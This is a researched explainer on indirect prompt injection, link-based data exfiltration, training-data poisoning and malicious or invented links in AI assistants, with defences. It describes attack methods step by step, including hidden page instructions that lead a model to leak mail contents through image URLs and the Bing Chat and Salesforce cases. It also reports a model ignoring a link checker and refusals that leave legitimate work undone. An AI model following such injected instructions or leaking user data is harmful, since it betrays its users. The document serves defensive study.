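# Indirect prompt injection and data poisoning through links in LLM responses and user-supplied references

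## How links carry data and instructions in an LLM system

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it, one short unit at a time. Products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot combine a model with ordinary software that lets it search the web, open pages, read a mailbox and show formatted answers. Users paste links into the chat, the software fetches the pages behind them, and the model writes links into its answers. The company that runs the assistant may later train a new model on the conversation, including any links in it.

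Attackers can exploit each of these uses. A web address can carry private data to whoever runs the server it names. The page at an address can contain instructions that the model follows as if its user had typed them, an attack researchers call indirect prompt injection. Text from that page can also end up in the data a vendor uses to train its next model. Planting text there to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants is called data poisoning.

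### What a web address gives away

A web address, or URL (Uniform Resource Locator), has a few parts that serve different purposes. MDN's *What is a URL?*, an introduction for web developers, describes the parts below. The examples use an imaginary shop.

| Part | Example | Purpose | Does the server receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Names the protocol for the request | No, but it settles how the browser connects |
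| Domain | `shop.example` | Names the server | Yes |
| Path | `/orders/2026` | Points to something on that server | Yes |
| Query | `?customer=ada` | Passes extra values to the server | Yes |
| Fragment | `#delivery` | Points to a spot within the page | No |

The path and query of a link are the obvious places to put data. *URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the internet standard on the subject, defines both as holding data that together identify a resource, and leaves the domain's owner to govern what comes after the domain. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore accept any path or query, and receives the data when the request arrives, even if no page exists at the address.

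A browser, or any other program that fetches an address, sends the full path and query to the server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses they receive. If a program requests an address on the attacker's server with somebody's password after the question mark, the attacker can read the password in the log. HTTPS doesn't prevent this, because it hides the path and query from eavesdroppers along the way, not from the server that receives the request. The browser removes the fragment before making the request, but a script on the loaded page can still read it and send it on.

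Berners-Lee notes that domains may change hands, so a link that was harmless when written may now lead to a stranger's server. The standard allows a user name before the domain, separated by an @ sign, and warns that this name can mislead readers by imitating a trusted domain.

### From Markdown to network requests

Models usually format their answers in Markdown, a notation that marks headings, links and images with ordinary punctuation. For a link, the visible words go in square brackets and the address follows in parentheses. An image is written the same way, with an exclamation mark in front. The chat window translates the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and displays the result.

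A Markdown image differs from a Markdown link by one character, but the browser requests an image automatically in order to display it, whereas it requests a link only when the user clicks. If the image's address points to an attacker's server and includes private data in its query, the browser sends the data to the attacker as soon as the answer appears on screen. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does nothing beyond ordinary use of the assistant. Johann Rehberger reported such a flaw to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft responded that May by stopping Bing Chat from loading images in general.

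Link previews in messaging apps are another route. When a link appears in a conversation, Slack or Telegram may automatically fetch a title, some text and a picture to display beside it. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out that this fetch can leak any private data in the link's address. PromptArmor, a security vendor, describes the same risk for AI agents that people operate through such apps. If previews are off, the user would typically have to click the link to send the request.

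### One stream of text, several authors

Before a model answers, the software around it assembles the model's input, called the context window. This contains the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation, including the user's latest message, and any pages, emails or search results that the model's tools have returned. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special markers, called role tags, label which parts come from the user and which come from a tool.

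*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker influences a model without access to the application by placing prompts in data that the application is likely to retrieve. The prompt may be on a public page that a search returns, in an email to the victim, or in a snippet that the victim copies from the attacker's site, and it may be invisible to a human reader. To test this, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant that could search, open URLs, read and send email, look into an address book and keep notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, on pages with instructions hidden in HTML comments. They report worked examples rather than success rates, and newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, but the tools they gave the mock assistant are now common.

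In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses a comparison with databases to explain why a language model doesn't simply ignore commands in a web page. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the contents of the field as a command. David C says a language model has no such division between data and commands to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

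One can measure how well a model keeps the two apart. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model *g* as a function of two inputs, the first for instructions and the second for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a stray instruction *x*. The separation score is then

sep(*g*) = E D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

where D measures how much the model's outputs differ between the two placements of *x*, and E averages over many such triples. A model that merely glued its two inputs together would score zero, since it would respond to *x* in the same way wherever *x* stood.

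The score itself cannot be computed for real models, so Zverev and colleagues inserted stray questions with one-word answers into the data. In one task, the model must classify the mood of a business text that also contains a question asking what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text. Their practical score is the percentage of stray questions a model leaves unanswered in the data, counting only those it answers when they appear among the instructions. Nine models of the time scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped generate the test and still answered hundreds of stray questions. Further training raised the average score of the seven open models to 95.5%, but they then answered only 50.0% of the questions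 they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%.

Newer models are better at resisting plain injections, but they still seem to have the underlying weakness. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had agents summarise a web page that hid a fake user command to upload a secret file. One model complied in 26% of cases, and the others in at most 2%. When the hidden text also imitated a model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

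To find out why, they trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four open models. The training text stayed the same and only the role tag around it changed, so the classifiers could learn only how the tag affects that activity. When text written in a user's style was placed inside tool-output tags, the classifiers still assigned it a 76–88% probability of being user text. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, injected commands succeeded 2% of the time when the classifiers rated them least like user text and 70% of the time when they rated them most like it. These results suggest that the style of the text outweighs its tag. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and whether the largest commercial systems work the same way remains open.

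There is some disagreement about how permanent the flaw is. David C thinks developers may never fully mitigate it. Zverev and colleagues expect a solution to need fundamentally new approaches, perhaps in model architecture, and Ye and colleagues also hope for changes in model design and training. The disagreement matters little to anyone building a system today, because neither side offers a model that reliably distinguishes its user's instructions from a stranger's.

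### When a thief can succeed

A model that follows a stranger's instructions does harm only in so far as it has something to do harm with. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together allow an attacker to steal data:

- the system has access to private data;
- it takes in untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can influence;
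- it can communicate with the outside in some way that could carry the data.

The last condition is easy to meet without noticing. Willison counts any web request a tool can make, including one that loads an image, and even a link the user has not yet clicked. He lists seventeen reports from researchers describing this kind of attack on products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Meeting the conditions makes theft possible, but an attempt may still fail because models do not respond the same way every time.

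Theft is only part of the subject, because a link to a fraudulent page can hurt a user whose assistant holds no private data. An assistant can also take a mistaken action when there is no attacker. Zverev and colleagues show a simulated email client that was told only to summarise, but tried to send a confirmation because a friendly message about a team event asked the recipient for one.

The conditions also leave out what happens in training. Someone who wants to influence a future model doesn't need the user's data or a way to send it out. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a case that fits the conditions poorly, in which a model with a backdoor sends a user's details out in the address of a seemingly normal search request. A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the instruction doesn't come from any page the model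 reads at the time. If "untrusted content" included training data, keeping hostile pages away from the running assistant would no longer be enough to rule out that condition.

### A page summary, step by step

Suppose a user has connected an assistant to her mailbox. A colleague sends her a link to a page comparing conference hotels, and she asks the assistant to summarise the page. The page's owner has put an instruction in its description field, which browsers do not display. The assistant answers with a summary and some links, and the vendor keeps the conversation for training.

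| Step | Who wrote the text | Who makes the request | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She pastes the address and asks for a summary | The user; her colleague supplied the address | Her browser, to the vendor | Her own message |
| 2. The assistant fetches the page | The page's owner | The vendor's server, to the hotel site | Perhaps a note that the assistant is reading |
| 3. The software adds the page to the context window | The vendor, the user and the page's owner | Nobody | Nothing |
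| 4. The model follows the hidden instruction and opens her mail | Her correspondents | The vendor's server, to the mail service | Perhaps a note, perhaps nothing |
| 5. The model requests an address that contains text from her mail | The model, on the page owner's instruction | The vendor's server, to the attacker | Usually nothing |
| 6. The model answers and the chat window displays it | The model, partly from the page | Her browser if there is an image; a messaging app if it makes previews | A summary with links |
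| 7. She clicks a link | The model, or the page's owner if the model copied the link | Her browser, to the linked site | The linked page |
| 8. The vendor stores the conversation and later trains on it | All of the above | Nobody outside the vendor | Nothing |

In a run without an attack, steps 4 and 5 do not happen, but the user could hardly tell the difference. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at eBay in *Silent Egress*. They gave an agent the same request each time, "summarize this page", pointed it at pages with hostile text in fields such as the title and description, and recorded the network traffic. The agent sent out data in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the text of the final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. When the attack split a secret over several requests, the leakage measured in any single request fell by 73%, which makes the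 leak harder for a filter to detect.

The 89% figure should not be generalized to commercial assistants, because the agent ran on one small model, qwen2.5:7b, with minimal instructions, and the secrets were already in its context, so it never had to open a mailbox. The method of inspecting the traffic does generalize, because the summary alone would have looked normal. Lan and colleagues propose a separate term, implicit prompt injection, for hostile text that enters through an automatic preview. The definition by Greshake and colleagues already includes unsolicited email and invisible text, and is broad enough to cover this case too.

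### Three harms that come apart

The example contains three harms: the user visits a bad page (step 7), a request sends out private data (steps 5 and 6), and hostile text enters later training (step 8). They may well occur together, but none depends on the others.

A link in a model's response can lead the user to a malicious page. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to tell a user that he had won a gift card and had to verify his account, and they note that the chat could then direct him to a phishing page through a disguised link. Markdown makes this easier because a link's visible text need not resemble its address. Such a link can harm the user even if it contains no private data and the vendor deletes the chat the same day. A model may also produce one without any injection, by inventing an address that a fraudster has registered.

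A single link sometimes combines these harms. In another session, Bing Chat persuaded a user posing as a journalist to give a name, then offered him a link with the scrambled name in the URL fragment. Browsers do not send the fragment to the server, so the attacker would have needed the user to click the link and a script on the page to collect the name.

Data can leak even if the user never opens a link. In the eBay experiment, the agent made the request itself and its answer looked harmless. This would have been true even if nobody had stored the conversation. OpenAI checks addresses before ChatGPT fetches them automatically. The check is meant to stop private data from leaving in the address, and OpenAI expressly does not promise that the page is trustworthy or free of misleading instructions.

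Hostile text can reach training even when the assistant behaves correctly. Suppose the model ignores the hidden instruction and summarises the hotels correctly, and the user clicks on nothing. If the vendor stores fetched pages with the conversation, the instruction is still in the training record. Measuring how much such text can change a model requires poisoning experiments. Any effect would appear later, probably to other users, which makes it hard to trace. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by when they take effect, and separates those that persist in an assistant's stored notes from those that persist in training data or the model's weights. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests either kind, although this finding rests on a single author's classification. A vendor can remove fetched pages before training, but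 anything the model copied from them into its answer, including links, would still be in the record.

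## Checking the links a model gives to users

A bad link can get into an answer in several ways. The model may invent an address or repeat a scam address it learned in training. If it searches the web, a malicious page may be among the results. An address may also have been correct when it was written down, but the domain has since lapsed and someone else has registered it. These links all look alike to the user, but they need different checks. For example, checking whether a page exists will expose most invented addresses but won't detect a scam page that is still online.

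### Invented addresses

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a July 2025 test by Netcraft, which sells phishing detection and takedown services. Its researchers asked models of the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using ordinary wording such as saying that they had lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames (full server names) on 97 domains. The brands owned 64 of these domains, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. Netcraft's headline figure of 34% for suggestions outside the brands' control matches the count of domains (33 of 97). Anyone could register one of the unclaimed domains and put a copy of the brand's login page on it.

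Netcraft's test counted each hostname once, however often the models gave it, so it can't show that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own, as Netcraft concludes. If a model gave the right address nine times and a wrong one once, the test would count one right and one wrong. The test also covered only one family of models, and Netcraft mentions no search tool.

Models with web search can still cite invented addresses, even though they could copy the address of a page they have just retrieved. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested each address that ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had cited in answer to research questions. They looked up the failures in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and counted an address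 as invented if the archive had no copy from any date. By that standard, the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their addresses. Including pages that had existed but were now gone, between 5.4% and 18.5% of addresses failed to open.

Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for models that search once. Google's agent accounts for the difference. It invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent combining many pages may blend their addresses into plausible new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system. In a separate test on 2,177 questions written by experts, 4.2% of the addresses from Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to open, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet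 4.5.

An invented link is a security problem when nobody owns its domain yet, because an attacker can register it. An invented page on a real newspaper's site wastes the reader's time, but an outsider can't take it over. *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, separates the two cases. Unit 42 sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models released in 2025. Of the 2.1 million different addresses the models produced, 37% led nowhere. About half of these were missing pages on registered domains, some 40% were missing subdomains, and 10.8%, roughly 87,630 addresses, used an unregistered domain. Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown because each address contains only one registrable domain.

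The 37% can't be used to estimate the rate in normal use, because Unit 42 designed its prompts to make models invent web addresses. One prompt asked for the payment test site of a postal service's online marketplace, as if such a site existed. The team then monitored whether anyone registered the invented domains. On 8 March 2026 the models produced a domain resembling the marketplace's own, and on 31 March somebody registered it and put up a phishing site. Somebody registered another invented postal domain after 51 days and used it to offer visitors a malicious Android app.

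Unit 42 presents these cases as attackers exploiting domain names that language models invented. The cases don't show where the attackers got the names, or that any victim arrived through a chatbot. In one case, involving a bank in the United Arab Emirates, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. Phishers and models both make up plausible domain names for banks, so some will match by chance, especially when the list of candidates is this long. The risk to a user who follows such a link is the same wherever the attacker got the name.

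### Scam addresses learned in training

In November 2024 a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on Pump.fun, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Pump.fun offered no official way for programs to trade there, but a scam site claimed to provide one, and its documentation used almost the same words as the user's request. ChatGPT wrote code that sent the scam site the private key to the user's wallet, which gives complete control over the money in it. The user spent several rounds debugging the code with ChatGPT. Within 30 minutes of the final version running, about $2,500 had left the wallet.

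The scammers behind this theft had spread their documentation over GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust. Netcraft, which investigated the scam, found dozens of GitHub repositories promoting it and at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into public projects. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), who start from this theft in *Scam2Prompt*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, regard it as a sign of contaminated training data. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, attribute it to ChatGPT Search, in which case the address may have come from a page that ChatGPT had just retrieved.

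To find out whether models produce scam addresses without searching, Chen and colleagues built a pipeline that turns known scam sites into ordinary coding requests:

1. They took two public lists of scam addresses, with 187,555 and 119,828 entries, and found 28,570 pages that still loaded.
2. A program reduced each page to its visible text.
3. Three language models read the text and wrote short coding requests related to it, 265,114 in all.
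4. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) wrote code for the requests.
5. A program extracted the addresses from the code and looked them up with three reputation services. If any service flagged an address, the code counted as malicious.

On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate varied from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the request and which wrote the code. These rates don't represent everyday programming, because the instructions in step 3 asked for requests likely to lead a model to that specific scam page. Some requests named the scam site, so a model could copy the domain from the request.

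Chen and colleagues next made a benchmark for newer models. They began with the 3,150 requests, about 1.2% of the total, for which all four models had produced malicious code. They kept all 1,159 that didn't mention a scam address and a random 400 of the 1,991 that did. Reviewers then removed 182 that weren't coding tasks. Of the 1,377 that remained, 342 mention a scam site, and about half have nothing to do with cryptocurrency.

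They gave these requests to seven models released in 2025:

| Model | Malicious, of all requests | Malicious, of completed requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
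| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 0.9% |

The benchmark contains only requests that four earlier models had failed, so those four score 100% by construction. The newer models' rates, from 12.9% to 47.3%, show how often they share those failures, and are not evidence of a tenfold deterioration from 4.24%. When Chen and colleagues retested GPT-4o two months after the main test, its rate had fallen from 100% to 50%. They think OpenAI may have updated the model. Selection could also explain some of the fall, since hosted models' answers vary from run to run and a request that produced a scam address once may not do so again. Chen and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and warn against treating its results as base rates.

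Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead comes from refusals. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, its malicious rate was 22.3% and GPT-5's was 25.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Refusals protect the user but can also leave a legitimate task undone.

Most of the models did at least as badly on requests that named no scam site, so copying from the request can't be the main explanation. Chen and colleagues infer that scams have contaminated training data on a large scale (a later section covers how scam pages get into it). That is plausible, but 1,105 of the 1,853 malicious domains that the models produced for these requests were missing from the original scam lists. Some may be names that a model made up and a scammer had also thought of, as with the bank in the Emirates, and the test doesn't show which domains came from training data.

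General-purpose safety filters hardly helped. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, using a safety model derived from Meta's Llama Guard, caught at most 0.7% of any model's malicious programs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious outputs, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. These filters examine only the text, and code that contacts a scam site looks much like code that contacts any other site. Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a web search and told it to verify every address in its code, which reduced its malicious rate from 50.0% to 29.4%. In many of the remaining cases, the search found nothing that clearly identified the scam. In others, the search returned the evidence, but the model used the address anyway.

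### Malicious results in AI search

Luo and colleagues tested seven search assistants: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity Pro, Copilot, TextCortex, Grok, Doubao and Kimi. They picked 100 websites they had confirmed as malicious, had GPT-4o extract five keywords from each, and typed the keywords into every assistant. About 34% of the answers cited a malicious site, and about 24% cited one without warning the user or pointing to the genuine site. Doubao did this in 10 of 100 answers, ChatGPT Search in 12 and Grok in 41.

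These queries came from the scam pages themselves, so these rates also overstate what an average user would encounter. When Luo and colleagues reworded the keywords as natural questions, citations without warnings fell from 12 to 5 for ChatGPT Search and from 26 to 18 for Perplexity, but rose from 32 to 40 for Kimi.

There are signs that chatbots have also given users malicious links in real attacks. When Netcraft asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the first link led to an imitation of the bank's site on Google Sites, a free hosting service. Microsoft (2026) reported a campaign that secretly used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency and reached some victims through chatbots as well as manipulated search results. According to Help Net Security's *AI chatbot recommendations lure users to cryptojacking malware sites*, Microsoft found in April 2026 that people asking chatbots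 where to download software had received links to the attackers' domains. Microsoft inferred this from traffic records that listed chatbots as a possible source of visits, and cautioned that it was relying on correlated data. Chatbots probably sent some victims to these sites, but the number is unknown.

A model can link to a lapsed domain whether it recalls the address or finds it by search, because training data is always somewhat out of date and search indexes also contain old entries. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, 6.6% of the addresses from OpenAI's research agent had existed at some point but no longer opened. Most of those domains may still belong to their old owners, but a stranger can register any that lapse and receive the visitors who follow old links. Unit 42's watch list included a previously registered domain that resembled the name of a European bank. Somebody registered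 it again 35 days after the models produced it.

### Finding every address and confirming that it exists

The software around the model should check the links after the model has written its answer and before the user sees it. Models are bad at recognizing malicious addresses. *MalURLBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 61,845 attack cases that disguised malicious addresses through their subdomains, paths or parameters, and the attacks often succeeded. A model may also ignore the results of a check it has run. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5 nano a link checker, and it kept proposing addresses that the checker had already rejected, in some cases over 14 rounds.

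The software first has to find the addresses. Links in Markdown are easy to find, but the address in the wallet theft appeared only inside code. Programs often store the start of an address in one place and add the path in another, so a search for complete links will find only part of the address. It may entirely miss a domain written without "https" or assembled from several pieces of text. A broader search also picks up made-up example addresses, and flagging those would clutter good code.

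Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a small tool that tests whether an address exists. It requests the page's status and, if the server returns "not found", looks for an archived copy. If there is one, the page probably existed once and has since been removed; otherwise, the model probably invented the address. When models could call the tool and correct their own citations, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

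The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, because some sites block automated visitors or put their pages behind a paywall. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser and found that 89% were live or at least accessible to a person. Software that deleted every unclassified link would therefore delete mostly good ones. Links to academic publishers would be affected most, since those publishers blocked many of the automated requests.

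An existence check doesn't verify who owns a page. It rejects a link to an invented domain only until an attacker registers the domain and puts up a page there. The check also sends a network request, which could leak any private data in the link, as discussed in the next section.

### Comparing the address with official domains

When a user asks for a bank's login page, the software can compare the model's link with a list of domains the bank is known to own. This check works on the day an attacker registers a lookalike domain, before anyone has reported it. It would have stopped all 33 wrong domains in Netcraft's test if the list was complete.

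The list has to come from a source other than the pages the model is reading. Luo and colleagues built a website about a fictional species database and, about three weeks later, an imitation on a different domain. On the imitation, they wrote that it was the only official site and that the original was untrustworthy. They then asked Perplexity about the database, using eight underlying models. All eight accepted the imitation as authentic and attached warnings to the original.

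Small organisations are the hardest to cover. Netcraft reports that models did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global brands, and a vendor compiling a list would probably start with the global brands. Programming requests are also difficult because an outside service may be legitimate. Pump.fun had no interface of its own, but honest third parties offered one, and a rule against every unofficial domain would have blocked them along with the scam. A bank may also use a separate domain for a new product or a foreign branch, and customers who see warnings on its real login pages will learn to ignore them.

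A genuine domain can also host a stranger's content. The false Wells Fargo page, for example, was on a domain that belongs to Google. The Decoder's *Attackers abuse shared ChatGPT and Claude chats to spread malware* describes attackers who use the link-sharing feature to publish chats made to look like outage notices or installation guides. In one case, also covered in Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware* (2026), the shared chat displayed a fake error page and offered malware disguised as ChatGPT's desktop app. The security firm Push Security found these chats in real attacks. Victims reached them through paid search ads, not through a model's answer, but if a model cited such a link, it would pass a check for OpenAI's official domain. For sites that host users' content, the list would have to include particular pages or accounts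 instead of the whole domain.

### Asking reputation services

Reputation services such as Google Safe Browsing keep lists of addresses known to be malicious. Chen and colleagues think it is necessary to look up every address in generated code before the user receives it, and at the time they knew of no commercial model that did so. The lookup would catch every failure in their benchmark, but only because they used the same kind of lookup to define a failure. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how many scams the services missed.

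The main gap in link checking is new domains, which have no history and which nobody has reported yet. Unit 42 saw domains go from registration to active attack within hours. Other scams go unnoticed for a long time. Chen and colleagues submitted newly found domains to a public list run by the cryptocurrency wallet maker MetaMask, which confirmed and added 62 of them. The researchers believe these sites had been active for over a year.

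In a letter to ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, the consultancy Interisle (2026) reported that by June 2026 security providers had blocklisted 10% of the generic domains (such as those ending in .com) registered during 2025. That proportion is high enough to justify examining new domains more closely, but blocking them all would shut out many new businesses among the other 90%.

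More aggressive detection has a similar drawback. Luo and colleagues built a defence that combined GPT-4o with a classifier trained to recognise malicious addresses. It dealt with about 83% of the high-risk answers, but it labelled 34.42% of harmless addresses as malicious. With its provocative prompts, Unit 42 found that roughly 6 in every 1,000 links were malicious. At that share, a detector with the same error rate would raise about 342 false alarms per 1,000 links and catch at most 6 malicious ones, so few users would keep reading its warnings.

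Even a careful list of malicious addresses contains errors. If a criminal hijacks a legitimate site, its address can stay on the list after the owner recovers the site. Chen and colleagues counted an address as malicious if any one of three services flagged it. A product could wait for two services to agree, which would block fewer legitimate sites but take longer to catch new scams. A sensible compromise is to remove a link when the evidence is strong and add a warning when it is weak.

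### Following redirects and showing the destination

A server can answer a request by redirecting the browser to another address. Shortened links always work this way, and an attacker can use an innocent-looking address to send users to a malicious one. The checker has to follow each redirect and repeat the earlier checks on every domain in the chain. Many legitimate sites also redirect visitors, for example to a regional version or a login page, so a redirect alone doesn't justify a warning.

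The checker may still receive a different page from the one the user sees. Unit 42 describes attackers who serve harmless content to automated visitors and phishing pages to people, or who hide the page behind a CAPTCHA to keep programs out. A page can also change after the check, so a link in an old conversation that was safe when the model wrote it may lead somewhere else months later. Checking again when the user clicks reduces this risk, but it adds a short delay and lets the vendor know which links its users open.

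Finally, the chat window can show where a link goes by displaying the registered domain beside the visible text. In the address `mybank.shop.example`, for example, the owner of `shop.example` chose the word "mybank", and the bank may have nothing to do with the site. Highlighting `shop.example` makes this easier to notice.

This last safeguard depends on the user knowing the right domain, and people who ask a chatbot for a login page often don't know it. Netcraft also expects people to look less closely at addresses that come from an assistant. If the address is inside a program, the user may never click a link. The user whose wallet was emptied ran the code himself, and it contacted the scam site without showing him a link.

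## Stopping the chat window from loading remote content unasked

Checking where a link leads helps a user who is about to click it. Images need other safeguards because the chat window loads them without a click, which sends any private data in their URLs to the server hosting them.

The safeguards in this section are part of the software that displays the answer, so they work even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions. Microsoft (2025) includes "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences against indirect prompt injection. This blocking is limited to known methods, and most of the failures below involved a route that the vendor had overlooked.

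### The image leak and its first fixes

Johann Rehberger demonstrated the leak in 2023 on Bing Chat, which could read the web page that the user had open. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, his report, describes an attack that needs only a comment or an advertisement on that page:

1. The user opens the page and starts chatting with Bing. The page also contains a secret.
2. The attacker's text tells the model to wait for two turns of conversation, so nothing odd happens at first.
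3. The model writes an image address containing a short summary of the page and the conversation, plus any passwords it can see. It encodes the summary in base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.
4. The browser requests the image, and the attacker decodes the summary from the server's log.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed it. His attack no longer worked, at least partly because Bing Chat now had a Content Security Policy (CSP), which sets the sites a browser may load a page's content from. The policy allowed images from a few trusted domains, and the four he listed all belonged to Bing.

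OpenAI learned of the same flaw in ChatGPT in April 2023 but did not release a fix until December. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT website now sent the image's address to an OpenAI server to check whether it was safe. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger describes testing 36 addresses on his own site that differed only in one letter or digit. Nine passed the check, so ChatGPT could still spell out short messages by loading one image per character. He used this to send "hi" to his server. The iPhone app did not run the check.

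Anyone can read a CSP in the browser, but OpenAI did not publish the criteria for its check, and Rehberger could not work out why one address passed and another failed. Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" and expected attackers to hide data in subdomains or file names. The security vendor Tenable (2025) reported another bypass to OpenAI in December 2024, which OpenAI had not fixed when Tenable published its advisory. OpenAI has since described a newer check, which a later section covers.

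### Showing no external images

The simplest safeguard is never to load images from other sites. Google's Gemini does this with a sanitizer, a program that cleans up the answer before the user sees it. Google says, in a description quoted by the security vendor Checkmarx, that the sanitizer identifies external image addresses and does not render them. Users lose product photos, maps and charts hosted elsewhere, but the chatbot's provider can still display pictures that it generates or stores itself.

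A less drastic option is to ask the user before loading each image. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* recommends that HuggingChat, an app for chatting with models, do this and show the image's full address. In PromptArmor's test, a user uploaded confidential financial figures and added a page of customer reviews from another site. Hidden text on that page made the model write a one-pixel image with the figures in its address. A user shown the address might have spotted the revenue figures, but would be less likely to recognise them in base64. PromptArmor told Hugging Face about the flaw on 1 December 2025 and published it after receiving no response.

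Vendors disagree about whether the leak is a flaw. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, records that xAI closed Rehberger's 2024 reports about its Grok assistant as "Informational". When a researcher reported image leaks in Google's coding tool Antigravity in November 2025, Google called them intended behaviour, although Gemini's sanitizer blocks the same leak. Google did list data exfiltration through prompt injection as a known issue for Antigravity and said it was working on fixes. Checkmarx reports that Microsoft did not consider a zero-click image leak in Copilot Chat a vulnerability and did not commit to fixing it.

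A safeguard in one product is therefore weak evidence that the vendor's other products, or even other versions of the same one, are protected. Rehberger found an image leak in Claude's iPhone app, and Anthropic had fixed it by December 2024. He warns that mobile apps often have this flaw.

### Naming the sites that may supply images

A content security policy (CSP) lets the vendor allow some external images without allowing all of them. The server sends the policy with the page, and the browser checks each request against it. The `img-src` rule lists the permitted sources of images, while `connect-src` covers requests made by the page's scripts. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends blocking everything by default and allowing only the domains the product needs, without wildcards. A wildcard such as `*.shop.example` allows every subdomain of `shop.example`.

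An assistant with a strict content security policy (CSP) cannot show pictures from arbitrary websites, and someone has to keep the list of allowed sites up to date as the product changes. A CSP also has no effect on mobile apps that load images without a browser, and it does not stop the user from clicking a link that contains private data.

The browser checks whether a domain is on the list but doesn't check who owns it. In 2025 Sasi Levi of the security vendor Noma found that Salesforce's policy still allowed images from `my-salesforce-cms.com`, a domain whose registration had expired. Noma registered it for $5, according to BeyondMachines, and named the flaw ForcedLeak.

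In the attack Willison (2025) describes, Noma submitted an enquiry containing instructions through a Salesforce web form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers, known as leads. Anyone can fill in the form. When an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, about the enquiry, the agent looked up the email addresses of the company's leads and put them into an image URL on the expired domain. Noma told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the theft "would have been impossible" without a way around the CSP.

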